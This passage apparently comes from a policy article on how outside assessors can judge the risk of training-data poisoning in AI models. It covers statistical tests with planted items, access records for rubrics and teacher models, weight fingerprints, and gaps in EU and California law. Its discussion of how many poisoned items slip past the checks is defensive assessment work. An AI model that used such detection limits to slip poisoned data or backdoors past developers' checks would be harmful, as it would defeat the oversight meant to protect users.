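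The test needs enough items to give a useful estimate. If the checks catch 90 out of 100, the true catch rate is probably between 83% and 94%. If they catch 18 out of 20, it could be from about 70% to 97%, so between 3 and 30 of an attacker's 100 items might get past the checks. The assessor should also ask how many ordinary items the same checks flagged.

The last request is for access records covering graders and teacher models. They should show who changed a rubric, a judge's instructions or a test program, when they changed it, and who approved the change. The developer should also be able to show that the teacher weights it used match the fingerprint of the version it tested.

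If a developer refuses to provide any of this, the assessor can still use the high end of each range and state that they did so because the information was missing.

Existing law gives outside assessors little help. The public summaries that the EU and California require are too general for assessing poisoning risk. The EU's AI Act also requires most providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on the type, origin and number of their data points and on how they filtered them, but providers have to show it only to regulators who ask. The act's rules for high-risk systems mention data poisoning and call for measures against it where appropriate.

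None of these rules specifically requires limits per contributor, tests with planted items or access records for graders. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US standards agency NIST write a security framework covering all of model development, and that the government hire private companies to test frontier models by trying to poison them. Both measures would depend on developers' voluntary cooperation. For now, a large customer that writes these requests into its contract is more likely to get answers than a member of the public who relies on the law.
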